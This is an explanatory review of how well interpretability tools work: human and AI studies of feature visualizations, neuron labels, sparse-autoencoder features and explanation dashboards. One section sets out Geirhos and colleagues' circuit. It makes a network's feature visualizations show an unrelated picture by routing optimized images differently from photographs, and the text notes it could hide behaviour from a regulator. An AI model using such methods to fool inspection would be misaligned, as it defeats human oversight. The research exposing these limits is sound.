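Olah and colleagues had claimed, more specifically, that feature visualization separates what causes a unit's response from what merely occurs alongside the cause. If all the photographs that most strongly activate a unit show dogs' faces, a viewer can't tell whether the unit responds to the whole face or just the eyes. A picture generated solely to activate the unit might show which.

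Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested this with two copies of a photograph that strongly activates a unit. They covered a square patch in each copy, placing it where it reduced the activation most in one and least in the other. Participants had to pick the copy that activated the unit more. Someone who knows what causes the response should find this easy.

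Five groups of 50 crowd workers took part. The group without reference images got 60% right. The groups with feature visualizations, photographs, a mixture of the two, or photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch each got about 67%. Two of the researchers took the test and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher, so a lack of effort by the crowd workers doesn't explain the low scores.

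Two simple rules that use no information about the unit did nearly as well. Always choosing the copy in which the main object is still visible is right 63% of the time, and so is always choosing the copy whose patch hides the less varied part of the image.

The patches always had the same size and shape, so they may have covered too much or too little of what a unit responds to. That would make the task harder for everyone, but it doesn't explain why feature visualizations had no advantage over photographs. A few units were easy, such as one that seemed to respond to yellow and black, but scores for most were close to chance.

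### Nine models and harder pairs

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the original two-choice task on a much larger scale. The researchers collected more than 130,000 responses about 767 units in nine image models, and 76,000 of those responses passed quality checks. The models ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million, and some had trained on 400 million images instead of about a million.

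Participants got about 80% right with photographs for all nine models, and did slightly worse on the newest designs than on GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old. Larger models could have been expected to be easier to interpret, because a model with more units can represent fewer concepts with each one, and models trained on more data make decisions more like people's. Feature visualizations were again less helpful than photographs.

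In this version of the task, the two test photographs came from the extreme ends of each unit's range. For two of the models, the researchers then made the task harder by using slightly less extreme test photographs, starting at the 99th percentile, where only 1% of images make the unit respond more strongly. The reference images stayed the same. Scores fell sharply with reference photographs and almost to chance with feature visualizations. At the 95th and 85th percentiles, the researchers tested only reference photographs, and scores fell further. Units that were easy in the original task were not always easy in the harder versions.

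The harder task would have been unfair if a unit's strongest responses had formed a separate group with a different cause from its moderate ones. The researchers checked and found that activations tapered off smoothly.

In a collection of 1.2 million images, 12,000 produce responses above a unit's 99th percentile, and a typical display shows nine of them. A viewer can learn from those nine what the unit's strongest responses have in common, but may still be unable to predict its response to most images the network will process.

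Learned features were meant to be easier to interpret than channels. In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) ran a similar two-choice test on learned features from two image models, using an AI model, GPT-5.6-Terra, instead of people. Each pair held two images that the image model represents similarly overall but that one feature responds to very differently. Across four collections of images, the AI chose correctly 61% to 75% of the time after seeing a feature's top images. When given only a text label that it had written from top images, it scored 59% to 74%. These scores aren't comparable with the human ones because both the image pairs and the judge were different.

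Gu and colleagues point out that top images can't separate properties that always occur together. One feature may respond to the presence of a pattern and another to its density, and their top images can look almost identical. Showing the AI some images that the feature hardly responds to raised the AI's scores to between 68% and 77%.

They also tried a new kind of picture, made by raising or lowering one feature in the model's internal representation of a photograph. A decoder network then turned the altered representation back into an image to show what had changed. Adding these pictures to the top and bottom images improved the AI's score in seven of eight comparisons, but by at most 1.8 percentage points.

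### A circuit that produces the wrong picture

Human experiments measure how well people interpret pictures from ordinary networks. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, asked whether someone could build a network whose pictures are completely wrong.

They started with InceptionV1 and two units in its last layer, one for feathers ($F$) and one for another class, such as doughnuts ($D$). They wanted a new unit, $A$, that would respond to feathers in photographs but whose feature visualization would show a doughnut. To build it, they trained a small classifier, $E$, which outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for an image that activation maximization has produced. This is an easy distinction, because activation maximization starts from random noise and never produces anything that looks like a photograph. They then connected the units as follows, where $k$ is a large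 constant:

$$B = \max(0,\ D - kE), \qquad C = \max(0,\ F + kE - k), \qquad A = B + C$$

Suppose $k$ is 10, the doughnut unit $D$ outputs 2 and the feather unit $F$ outputs 6. For a photograph, $E$ is 1, so $B$ is $\max(0, 2 - 10) = 0$ and $C$ is $\max(0, 6) = 6$. $A$ then outputs 6, the same as $F$. During activation maximization, $E$ is 0, so $B$ is 2 and $C$ is $\max(0, 6 - 10) = 0$. $A$ then outputs 2, the same as $D$. The program that adjusts the image can therefore raise $A$ only by making the image more like a doughnut.

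Geirhos and colleagues added such a circuit for every unit in the last layer, so that each unit produced the picture of a different class. The network's top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which its first choice is correct, fell from 69.146% to 68.744%. This small loss comes from errors by the classifier $E$, which is right 99.49% of the time. They could also make the feature visualization look like the *Mona Lisa* by replacing $D$ with a unit whose weights are a copy of the painting.

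A second method needs no classifier. Activation maximization usually drives a unit's activation far higher than any photograph does. The researchers added a term to each unit that is zero within the range that photographs produce but largely determines the picture above it. In one layer of ResNet-50, another classifier, they made all 512 units produce nearly identical pictures without changing the network's accuracy.

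Both methods require someone to alter the network deliberately, which most developers have no reason to do. The main risk is that a company could hide something from a regulator who inspects its model with feature visualizations. The deception is also imperfect, because units $D$ and $F$ still produce their original pictures and someone who examined the connections could find the classifier. Geirhos and colleagues present the circuits mainly as proof that a unit's picture can be unrelated to its behaviour on photographs.

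### Does an ordinary network treat the pictures like photographs?

The fooling circuit works by sending photographs and feature visualizations along different paths. Geirhos and colleagues checked whether something similar happens in an unaltered network. They used the last layer of InceptionV1 because each unit there stands for one known class. If the feature visualization for the "cat" unit shows what the network responds to in cats, it should activate many of the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do.

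For each layer, the researchers ranked the units by activation and measured how closely the ranking for a picture matched the ranking for a photograph of the same class. They scaled the results so that 1 is the typical match between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the match between photographs of different classes. They used ten random classes because comparing all the images would have taken about 1,800 years of computation.

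In about the first two thirds of the layers, the pictures scored close to 0, meaning that the activations for a cat picture were about as similar to those for a pizza photograph as to those for a cat photograph. The match improved in the last third.

Any unusual image might produce this result, so the researchers also tested photographs of objects outside the network's 1,000 classes. In all but the last few layers, two photographs of the same unfamiliar object matched each other much better than the feature visualizations matched photographs of their own class.

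Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualization does not explain how networks process natural images. A defender could answer that a drawing of a cat has different textures from a photograph but still shows what a cat is. Geirhos and colleagues accept this for the early layers, but the mismatch extends to middle layers that, according to Olah and colleagues, respond to parts of objects. Still, the conclusion about feature visualization is broad for a test of one method on the output units of one network, and participants in the two-choice experiments did learn something from the pictures.

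Passing the test wouldn't prove that a picture is accurate. If every cow in the training data stands on grass, a unit might respond only to the grass. A realistic picture of a cow on grass would pass the test but wrongly suggest that the unit responds to cows.

### What a peak reveals about a function

Geirhos and colleagues also proved that knowing which input activates a unit most reveals very little about how the unit responds to other inputs, even if the viewer also knows which input activates it least.

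Take a unit with a single input $x$ between 0 and 1, such as the brightness of one pixel. A viewer learns that the activation has its lowest value, 0, at $x = 0.2$ and its highest value, 1, at $x = 0.8$. Both of these units fit:

| Input $x$ | 0 | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Unit 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

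Unit 1 stays at 0 until $x = 0.5$ and then rises in a straight line to 1 at $x = 0.8$. Unit 2 starts to rise at $x = 0.2$ and reaches 1 at $x = 0.5$. The viewer's safest guess for the activation at $x = 0.5$ is therefore 0.5, which is wrong by 0.5 for either unit. The viewer could do as well by ignoring where the two points are, because a guess halfway between the lowest and highest values is never wrong by more than half the range.

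The theorem extends this to any number of inputs. Let $D$ be any rule for turning the two extreme points into predictions. For every unit $f$, there is another unit $f'$ with the same extreme points for which

$$\max_x \left|f'(x) - D(x)\right| \ \ge\ \frac{f'_{\max} - f'_{\min}}{2}$$

This holds for neural networks in general, for functions made of straight pieces, and for functions that only rise or only fall. A second theorem shows that the viewer can't even reliably tell whether a new input's activation is closer to the highest value or the lowest.

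The exceptions all depend on knowing something else about the function. If it is constant, or a straight line with one input, the two points determine it exactly. Knowing a limit on its steepness can also help. If the viewer knows that the activation in the example never changes by more than 2 per unit of $x$, they can rule out both units in the table, which climb at a rate of 3.33, and conclude that the activation at $x = 0.5$ is between 0.4 and 0.6. For convex functions, which only curve upwards, the guaranteed error falls from half the range to a quarter. With two or more inputs, the extreme points determine some straight-line functions but not others.

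The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't conflict with the 82% that participants scored with feature visualizations. The natural interpretation of the pictures may have been right for the units they saw, but the theorem implies that they couldn't tell whether it was from the pictures alone. Geirhos and colleagues leave open how often ordinary training produces misleading units, though they note that their counterexamples are simple functions that a network could easily learn.

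They also found preliminary evidence that simpler units are easier to understand. Among 84 units from the 2023 experiment, people did better on units where the first steps of activation maximization pointed in nearly the same direction. The rank correlation was modest, at 0.36, and a second measure of simplicity showed no relationship.

Top-activating examples have some of the same weaknesses. They pass the test of matching photographs because they are photographs, but two units can share the same ten top-activating examples and still respond differently to similar images. The researchers say they could adapt their second fooling method to change which photographs activate a unit most.

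### One neuron, three meanings

Tools for language models rely mainly on the passages of text that activate a unit most, and these depend on the collection the tool searches. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied neurons in the last layer of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Among questions from Quora, the ones that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. In sentences from Wikipedia, the same neuron seemed to respond to historical events or to sentences beginning with a date. In a collection of novels, the top sentences described characters taking something out of a pocket or briefcase.

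To find out how common this is, the researchers compared 25 random neurons with 33 random directions, each an arbitrary weighting of all the neurons. Two annotators judged whether the sentences in each set of ten had anything in common. Some sets were random sentences, and the annotators didn't know which.

Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences for neurons, 82% of those for random directions and 14% of the sets of random sentences. Top sentences therefore usually have something in common, but a neuron's top sentences are no more likely to than a random direction's. On average, each neuron had 2.5 different patterns across four collections of text.

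The researchers trace this partly to how BERT arranges sentences. Each collection occupies its own region of the space of activations, and similar sentences lie close together within it. The sentences furthest along any direction are therefore often close to each other, so they tend to share a topic. The annotators' imagination also played a part, as one annotator found patterns nearly three times as often as another.

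Some neurons have a consistent meaning. For about 2% of the pairs of neurons and words the researchers checked, the word became steadily more or less common in all four collections as the neuron's activation rose, which would almost never happen by chance. But someone who has searched only one collection can't tell these neurons from the rest. The remedy is to search several different collections before naming a neuron.

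### Testing automatic labels

Automatic labels on learned features are easier to test at scale than pictures. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a procedure in which one language model writes a one-sentence description of a feature from passages that activate it, some only weakly. A second model then uses the description to predict which new passages will activate the feature. Some of these passages are near misses, which activate a similar feature but not the one being tested.

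Many labels do well on tests like this. *Activation Oracles* (2025) used a standard automatic test, with GPT-5 mini as the judge, to score labels for 20,000 learned features in each of three layers of the language model Qwen3-8B. About 15,000 labels per layer scored above 80%.

People can make accurate predictions from labels too. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), five medical experts read the labels of 30 features from a model that searches medical texts, and judged whether each feature would respond to a given passage. Their average judgement was right for 27 of the 30. This is a best case, because the researchers chose the 30 from the 60 features that scored highest on an earlier automatic test.

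A label can score highly even if it is too broad. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates this with six images (two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo) and a unit that responds only to pets. Recall is the share of the unit's activating images that fit the label. Precision is the share of images fitting the label that activate the unit. Overlap is the number of images that both fit the label and activate the unit, divided by the number that do at least one of these.

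| Label | Recall | Precision | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Only the overlap between the images a label fits and the images a unit responds to picks out the correct label. In one of the most common tests, people look at a unit's top images and judge whether the label fits. This measures only recall, so for a unit that responds to pets, it would rate "animal" as highly as "pet". Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 ways of scoring labels by making correct labels too narrow or too broad and checking whether the score fell. Only five passed both checks.

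One measure that failed is the AUROC, the probability that a judge rates a random passage that activates the feature above a random one that doesn't. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* and *Explanations that Transfer* both report it, but it can be misleading for features that are rarely active. Suppose that, out of 10,000 passages, a feature responds to 10, all about pets, and another 90 are about other animals. If the test uses the 10 active passages and 10 random inactive ones, the label "animal" will usually get all 20 right, because a random passage is unlikely to mention an animal. Yet the feature is inactive on 90 of the 100 passages that fit the label. Near misses address this problem because they include the passages that a broad label would get wrong.

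The problem can also lie in the feature itself. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested whether learned features respond to new text that resembles their examples. They gave a language model 15 passages that activate a feature, asked it to write ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new passages activated the feature. They didn't show the model the feature's label, because in early trials labels had made the new passages less likely to activate the feature. They think some labels were too general.

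Most of the features did well, but among 1,347 features in Gemma 2 2B with high interpretability scores, 82 responded to half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 to a fifth or fewer. To check the quality of the new passages, the researchers mixed some that had failed to activate a feature with real examples and unrelated text, and asked people to rate them. People judged 79% of the failed passages indistinguishable from the feature's examples, compared with 83% of the real examples.

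A gap like this matters if someone wants to use a feature as a detector, because a feature whose examples are all harmful requests may miss many other harmful requests. One known cause is that a general feature, such as one for mathematics, can stay inactive when a more specific one, such as one for algebra, responds instead. The problem may also be more common than 82 in 1,347. The researchers had to leave out 79% of the features they sampled, mostly because these were too rarely active or didn't respond to shortened versions of their own examples, and they note that this may have favoured simpler features. Larger sets of learned features did worse on average.

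### Exploration and confirmation

In their 2017 article, Olah and colleagues wrote that feature visualization by itself "will never give a completely satisfactory understanding", and they recommended combining it with other tools. Geirhos and colleagues, despite their results, still recommend feature visualizations for exploration but not for confirmation, and advise people to look at real examples as well. They add that even this combination may not be reliable, because other researchers have manipulated top examples too.

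In the 2021 test with covered patches, Zimmermann and colleagues gave one group five photographs and four feature visualizations, and this group did no better than those given only one type. Adding images that a unit does not respond to helped more. In the experiments by Borowski and colleagues, participants did better when they saw these as well as the top images, and some said they relied on them. The AI judge used by Gu and colleagues also did better when given both.

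ActiVis already allows this kind of comparison, because its matrix can include instances that barely activate a neuron. A user who thinks a neuron responds to questions about measurements could add questions about length, questions about cost and questions that contain no number. If the guess is wrong, one of those rows will probably show it. The top examples are a weaker test because they suggested the guess.

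## Do people understand models better with these tools?

People can feel sure they understand a model, and read a chart of it correctly, but still be wrong about what the model does. Studies of interactive tools often measure only one of these three things. The ActiVis case studies recorded what three employees said and did, and the two-choice experiments tested whether people could predict a single unit's behavior. Other researchers have let people explore a whole model and then checked what they got right.

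### Errors hidden in the data

For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about problems they often met at work. They then built these problems into a dataset from the 1994 US census and asked eleven other data scientists to explore it. The model used details such as age, education and occupation to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

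Six participants used a generalized additive model, or GAM, which learns a separate curve $f$ for each input $x$ and adds up the results:

$$\text{score} = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots$$

Each curve depends on only one input, so the software can draw it and a user can see how much each age raises or lowers the score. The other five participants used SHAP, a package that explains a trained model by dividing the credit for each prediction among the inputs.

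One planted error imitated a common way of filling in missing data. The researchers replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age in the dataset. The model then learned that 38-year-olds are especially likely to earn a lot, and its predictions spiked at that age.

| Planted problem | Participants who noticed |
|---|---|
| Missing ages filled in with 38 | 4 of 11 |
| One type of employer listed under three names | 1 of 11 |
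| Education recorded twice, in words and as a number | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours grouped into arbitrary bands | 3 of 11 |
| A model trained on 1994 data applied to the present | 10 of 11 |
| Too few examples to show how to improve the model | 8 of 11 |

Kaur and colleagues counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as noticing a problem, but the average participant still noticed only 2.5 of the six problems. Ten of the eleven participants realised that a model from 1994 might not work today, but people can see that without a chart. Four of the problems were in the data itself, and participants noticed these in 11 of 44 possible cases.

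Participants were still confident, rating their understanding of the charts 5.6 out of 7 on average. One wrote of the spike at 38, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another ran a statistical test on age, saw that the result matched SHAP's, and gave the highest possible confidence ratings. But the test used the same faulty data, so its result would have matched the chart whether or not the ages were real.

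Every participant had a tool, so this study can't show whether the charts helped or hurt.

### Scrambled charts

The researchers then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience, using the same data and models. These participants saw the results of commands that people in the earlier study had often run, but they could not explore for themselves. For 97 of them, the researchers rearranged the names on some charts so that the inputs with the least influence appeared to have the most.

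People who saw the scrambled charts were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they rated it just as ready for use as the others did and were no more likely to write down a suspicion. Across all groups, about two thirds of participants leaned towards deploying it. One person with four years' experience who saw scrambled charts wrote that they "don't see any red flags as confirmed by the explanations".

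Only 5.6% of participants accurately described the chart axis that shows how much each input contributed to a single prediction, and 54.6% did not understand it at all. Participants often mistook the contributions for the model's predictions.

This matters because both tools normally express contributions in log-odds, which the model adds up and then converts into a probability. A total of 0 corresponds to a probability of 50%, and a total of 1 to 73%. If a person's age contributes 0.5 and all the other contributions cancel out, the chance of a high income is 62%, not 50%.

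Participants who had used machine learning for longer gave lower deployment ratings, as did those who read the charts more accurately. This suggests that the charts can help skilled users make cautious judgements, although the researchers had not planned this analysis.

### A notebook without ready-made charts

Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) added the missing comparison in *Interpretability Gone Bad*. They preregistered their experiment, recording their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting any data. All 119 participants had experience with machine learning, and most were data scientists, engineers or researchers.

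The researchers divided the participants into five groups, each with a notebook that contained income data and a trained model. The control group had no ready-made explanations. Two groups had static charts, one from a GAM and the other from SHAP. The other two had interactive dashboards built on the same methods. Microsoft's Explanation Dashboard used the GAM, and Google's What-If Tool used SHAP. The dashboards let people sort and plot the data in different ways, or edit a person's details and watch the prediction change.

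Everyone answered five multiple-choice questions about the data and the model, including which change to a person's details would switch the prediction from low to high income.

| Group | Correct answers | Minutes on the questions | Effort (1 to 7) | Hints used (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ready-made explanations | 59.2% | 19.7 | 4.2 | 3.1 |
| GAM charts | 44.2% | 3.9 | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| SHAP charts | 42.4% | 4.6 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
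| Explanation Dashboard | 40.9% | 3.3 | 4.5 | 3.2 |
| What-If Tool | 41.7% | 4.6 | 4.7 | 3.5 |

The paper's abstract reports that people with tools were 17% less accurate, but the gap is about 17 percentage points. The four groups with tools averaged about 42% accuracy, more than a quarter lower than the control group's 59.2%.

Even 42% is a poor score on this test. Each question had five options and the researchers counted two as correct, so random guessing would score 40% on average.

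Participants did not choose at random, though. The wrong options included one that matched whatever stood out on the chart and one that matched a common assumption about income. One question showed how much each detail had contributed to a prediction and asked what the model had predicted. The correct answer came from adding up the contributions, while a tempting wrong answer was based on the large negative bar for the model's starting value. The published figures imply that people with tools gave 470 answers, of which 199 were correct, 200 were plausible but wrong, and 71 were wrong and implausible.

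### Settling for a good enough answer

Kaur and colleagues explain these results with Herbert Simon's idea of bounded rationality. People have limited time, information and mental capacity, so they usually settle for an option that is good enough. A diner, for example, might order a popular dish without considering the whole menu. This often works well, but it fails when the first plausible answer is wrong.

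As the researchers expected, static charts encouraged this kind of shortcut. They also expected the dashboards to make people explore for longer and answer more accurately, but people with dashboards spent about the same time as people with static charts and did no better. Dashboard users also reported more effort and used more than twice as many hints, and some called the dashboards stressful or burdensome.

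According to the researchers, people accepted the static charts quickly because they were easy to read, and gave up on the dashboards because they were tiring. People in the control group were far more likely to write their own code and read the documentation, which may have kept them thinking. This explanation fits the numbers, but the study measured bounded rationality only through time, effort, hints and answers. Badly designed charts, or another cause of quick wrong answers, could have produced much the same pattern.

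Experience did not make people less likely to settle for a plausible answer, but it made them slightly less likely to be misled by the option that stood out on the chart.

Participants who were less confident in their answers scored somewhat higher (a correlation of −0.25 between confidence and score). In the 2020 survey, by contrast, people who were more confident that they understood the charts also read them more accurately (a correlation of 0.49). The two findings are compatible, since people may be fairly good at judging whether they can read a chart but poor at judging whether they are right about the model.

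### Does lost time explain lost accuracy?

The control group, which had no tools, spent four to six times as long on the questions as the other groups, and this extra time might explain its better answers. Kaur and colleagues did not test this. They could have limited some people without tools to five minutes, or required some people with tools to work for twenty. If the people limited to five minutes scored about 42%, the main harm of the charts would be making people stop too soon. If they still scored near 59%, the charts themselves would be the more likely problem.

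The time figures are also rough. The control group's times had a standard deviation of 17.3 minutes, almost as large as the average, so a few very slow people may have raised the average. The researchers had trouble recording how long people spent exploring the data before they answered.

The control group had some help too. Their notebook included code for ranking the inputs by importance and a link to software that explains single predictions. For one question, the hint contained the chart that the other groups saw automatically. The experiment compares people who receive finished explanations with people who have to find or build them, so it doesn't show that explanations are useless.

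The researchers added the hints because they feared that people would quit the hardest condition. If many quit anyway, those who stayed may have been unusually diligent. The control group ended up about as large as the others, so there is no obvious sign that many quit.

Pay may also matter. Everyone received a $25 gift card regardless of performance, whereas an engineer whose model fails has a stronger reason to look carefully. Kaur and colleagues cite an experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which people solved mazes with help from an AI. People followed the AI's mistakes less often when the researchers changed the difficulty of the explanations or offered pay for good performance.

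### Would neural networks give the same result?

Both studies used models that made predictions from tables with columns such as age and occupation, and the charts related those columns to the predictions. Neither study examined the inside of a neural network. ActiVis and circuit tracers display neurons or learned features, which have no obvious names.

Familiar columns may have made the task harder in one way, because some participants answered from common sense instead of looking at the charts. The researchers chose income data partly because people already have beliefs about it. An engineer exploring unnamed neurons has fewer assumptions to fall back on.

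But people can also check familiar columns against what they expect. Anyone can ask whether it makes sense for income to jump at 38 and fall again at 39. Someone looking at neuron 221 has no such expectation, so a faulty display is harder to recognise. The tasks were also short, and the participants had never seen the models before. Bob, Dave and Carol at Facebook explored text classifiers from their own work, and might have noticed an odd result more easily. Nobody has run the 2024 experiment with a tool like ActiVis, so its results are a reason for caution about such tools but don't show how well they work.

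### Reading a display of a language model

Eidt and Feldhus (2026), in *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*, tested ELIA, a web application for looking inside OLMo-2, a language model with 7 billion parameters. One page shows a heatmap of how much each input word influenced the output. Another places the user's prompt on a map of tasks, such as translation or arithmetic. The third shows a circuit graph built from learned features. A second AI model, Qwen2.5-VL, explains each display in ordinary language.

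Eighteen computer science students used ELIA for about an hour and answered three multiple-choice questions about each page. Beginners got 95% right, intermediate users 98% and experts 100%. The students clearly preferred the interactive views and found the heatmaps confusing. Eidt and Feldhus found no significant link between students' experience and their scores, and suggest that ELIA helped beginners catch up.

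This is weak evidence, because the questions may have been easy. When nearly everyone gets nearly everything right, a test can't show much difference between beginners and experts, especially with 18 people. The paper reports no scores for students who saw the displays without the written explanations, or who had no tool at all. Students often relied on the person running the session for context.

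Perfect scores would show only that students understood the pages. ELIA's circuit graph comes from a transcoder with 512 learned features per layer, while the transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million in total. If ELIA's transcoder represents OLMo-2 badly, a student can describe the graph correctly and still misunderstand the model.

Eidt and Feldhus tested the graphs by removing the features and paths that the tool had picked out. This changed the model's output probabilities much more than removing random ones did, which shows that those parts matter to the output, but not that their labels are right.

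They also checked the AI-written explanations against the data behind the displays and confirmed between 87% and 100% of the statements, depending on the type of display. For statements without numbers, the checker was often Qwen2.5-VL again, which judged whether the claim was plausible. In one case, it approved a claim that OLMo-2's early layers pick out the basic elements of the text, on the grounds that this is "a well-established general principle". That is a reason to expect the claim to hold for most language models, but it isn't evidence about OLMo-2.

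Researchers could test understanding more directly by asking students to predict how OLMo-2 would answer a new prompt, or what it would say with one feature removed.

### More trust without better prediction

In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) asked 80 people with no technical training to each design a chatbot for emotional support by writing instructions for Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model from Meta. About half saw a circular diagram that used the model's activations to predict the chatbot's personality traits, such as empathy, honesty and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). The others chatted with their bot without seeing the diagram.

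To find a direction for each trait, the researchers collected responses that showed the trait and responses that showed its opposite, and subtracted the average activations of the second set from those of the first. The score is the length of the new prompt's activations along that direction:

$$s = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert b \rVert}$$

Here $a$ holds the activations for the last token of the user's instructions, and $b$ is the trait's direction. For example, if $a$ is (2, 1) and $b$ is (3, 4), the score is (6 + 4)/5 = 2. The program then rescales the scores so that users can compare traits.

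Participants rated the diagram's helpfulness 5.98 out of 7 and their wish to see it again 6.05. At the end, people who had seen it trusted their chatbot more than those who hadn't (5.60 vs. 5.13 out of 7), but they were no more confident that they could predict unintended behaviour. They revised their instructions about as often as the others, and their finished chatbots scored similarly on every trait.

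Even the effect on trust is doubtful. The group that would see the diagram already reported somewhat more trust before it appeared, though that difference could be due to chance. Trust changed by a similar amount in both groups during the session, so the diagram may have had little to do with the final gap.

Karny and colleagues also argue that people need such tools because participants misjudged 11 of 15 traits when they predicted their chatbot's personality. However, the researchers compared these predictions with the program's own scores, not with the chatbots' behavior. They had checked the scores against AI-written instructions that specified a trait at five different levels. The scores followed the specified levels closely for empathy and four other traits, but only weakly for hallucination, the tendency to make things up. This check shows that the scores reflect the instructions,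 which may differ from what the chatbot does in a conversation.

One participant's experience suggests that the diagram can be informative. They had asked for truth and honesty, the diagram indicated that the model was not prioritizing these, and the chatbot then told them something false. Researchers could find out how often the diagram is informative by asking people who had and hadn't seen it to predict the chatbot's replies.

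### Explanations written by AI

Many tools now add AI-written text to their displays. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) tested its effect with 128 people recruited online. Each participant saw seven charts or heatmaps that explained a model's predictions, including a SHAP chart of a patient's risk of death and a heatmap of possible faults on a circuit board. They saw each display twice, once without and once with an explanation by GPT-5.6 Sol, and half of them saw the explained versions first.

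After each display, participants rated two statements from 1 to 5. With explanations, their agreement that they understood how the model works rose from 3.61 to 3.96, and their trust in its prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01. The gains appeared for all seven displays and were largest among people who rarely used such charts. Only 75 participants passed every attention check, but their results were similar.

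The researchers asked no questions with right or wrong answers, so the study did not measure whether understanding improved. They acknowledge that a logical-sounding text might create an illusion of understanding. Their analysis suggests that nearly all of the increase in trust (0.24 of 0.26 points) came through the increase in perceived understanding. If participants only felt that they understood better, much of the added trust would have been misplaced.

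The wording of the explanations may have contributed to the gains in perceived understanding. GPT-5.6 Sol was told to include any relevant improvements in accuracy, and for the circuit board it wrote that heatmaps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3% in an earlier study. The circuit board display had the largest gain, 0.53 points. Readers could reasonably trust a tool more after learning that it had helped inspectors, without understanding the model any better. Testing the text without the accuracy figures would show how much they mattered.

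### Where tools have helped

The earlier study of circuit boards, by Senoner and colleagues, did measure correct decisions. They also found that heatmaps improved performance on medical images. Truss and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which explanations improved people's performance on average, though the effect depended on the type of explanation, the task and the user's expertise.

The circuit board task differs from the income questions because the inspector can look at the place the heatmap highlights and see whether a part is missing. The inspector doesn't need to trust the heatmap or know how the model works, so the heatmap can improve decisions without improving anyone's understanding of the model.

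Evidence on whether interaction helps is mixed. In 2019, Fred Hohman and colleagues presented Gamut, an interactive tool for exploring GAMs. The paper's subtitle calls it a "design probe", a prototype for learning how people work. According to Kaur and colleagues (2020), Gamut confirmed that interactivity plays an important role in data scientists' understanding and satisfaction. The 2024 experiment found that interactive dashboards gave no gain in accuracy over static charts from the same methods. A more focused tool might have done better, since the two dashboards offered many more functions than Gamut, which covers only one type of simple model.

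Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *RETRACE*, measured a benefit from combining interaction with summaries. Their tool, ReTrace, displays reasoning traces, the long working-out that some language models write before they answer. One small model's traces averaged more than 15,000 tokens on mathematical questions. Another AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, divides each trace into phases, such as defining the problem and checking the answer, and writes a short summary of each. Users can click on a phase to read the original text.

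Eighteen people, some from outside computing, compared three ways of reading reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1: plain text, an interactive view that shows the phases of the reasoning as blocks filling the screen, and an interactive view that arranges the phases along a timeline. With either interactive view, people understood the reasoning more accurately, felt it took less effort, and summarised the model's strategy better than with plain text.

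Some of this improvement may have come from reading the summaries in the interactive views. A fourth version with the same summaries as plain text would separate their effect from that of clicking and zooming.

Felder and colleagues do not claim that a trace accurately describes the process inside the model. A reader can follow every step of a trace without knowing whether the model used those steps to reach its answer. To find out, a researcher would have to change a step and see whether the answer changes.

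## How does exploration produce false findings?

ActiVis users look for cells that stand out, and in a large matrix some cells stand out by chance. Suppose a matrix has 100 neurons and 50 subsets, and no neuron really responds more to any subset than to the rest of the data. If a user flags every cell with a p-value below 5%, meaning that chance alone would produce an average at least that high less than 5% of the time, they will still flag about 250 of the 5,000 cells.

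Sorting brings the most misleading cells to the front. A user who sorts the columns by each subset in turn will see the highest value in the whole matrix. Among 5,000 random cells, this value is typically about 3.6 standard errors above normal, where a standard error is the usual size of chance variation in an average. A value that high would occur in one cell chosen in advance about once in 6,000 tries, so it looks like strong evidence to anyone who doesn't account for the other 4,999 cells.

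### One neuron, one subset

Alice, the fictional scientist in the ActiVis paper, defined subsets from 50 features and found a neuron that responded strongly to only one of them. If no neuron had any real preference, the probability that a given neuron had exactly one flagged cell would be

$$50 \times 0.05 \times 0.95^{49} \approx 0.20$$

About 20 of the 100 neurons would therefore seem to respond to a single feature. This assumes the 50 tests are independent, which is not quite true when subsets overlap.

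False findings are also more likely in small subsets, which users create whenever they follow up an unusual phrase or a rare combination of features. With 100,000 instances in a subset, chance differences between averages would be too small to see as a darker circle.

Alice could apply a correction for multiple comparisons. The simplest, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here lowers it from 0.05 to 0.00001. This keeps the chance of even one false flag below 5%. She could also collect a fresh sample of the same size and keep only the cells that pass the 5% threshold again. The table shows how each method would treat 5,000 cells with no real effect, and how often it would detect a real effect whose average size is 3 standard errors.

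| Method | False flags expected | Chance of detecting the real effect |
|---|---|---|
| 5% threshold, no correction | 250 | 91% |
| Bonferroni correction | 0.05 | 10% |
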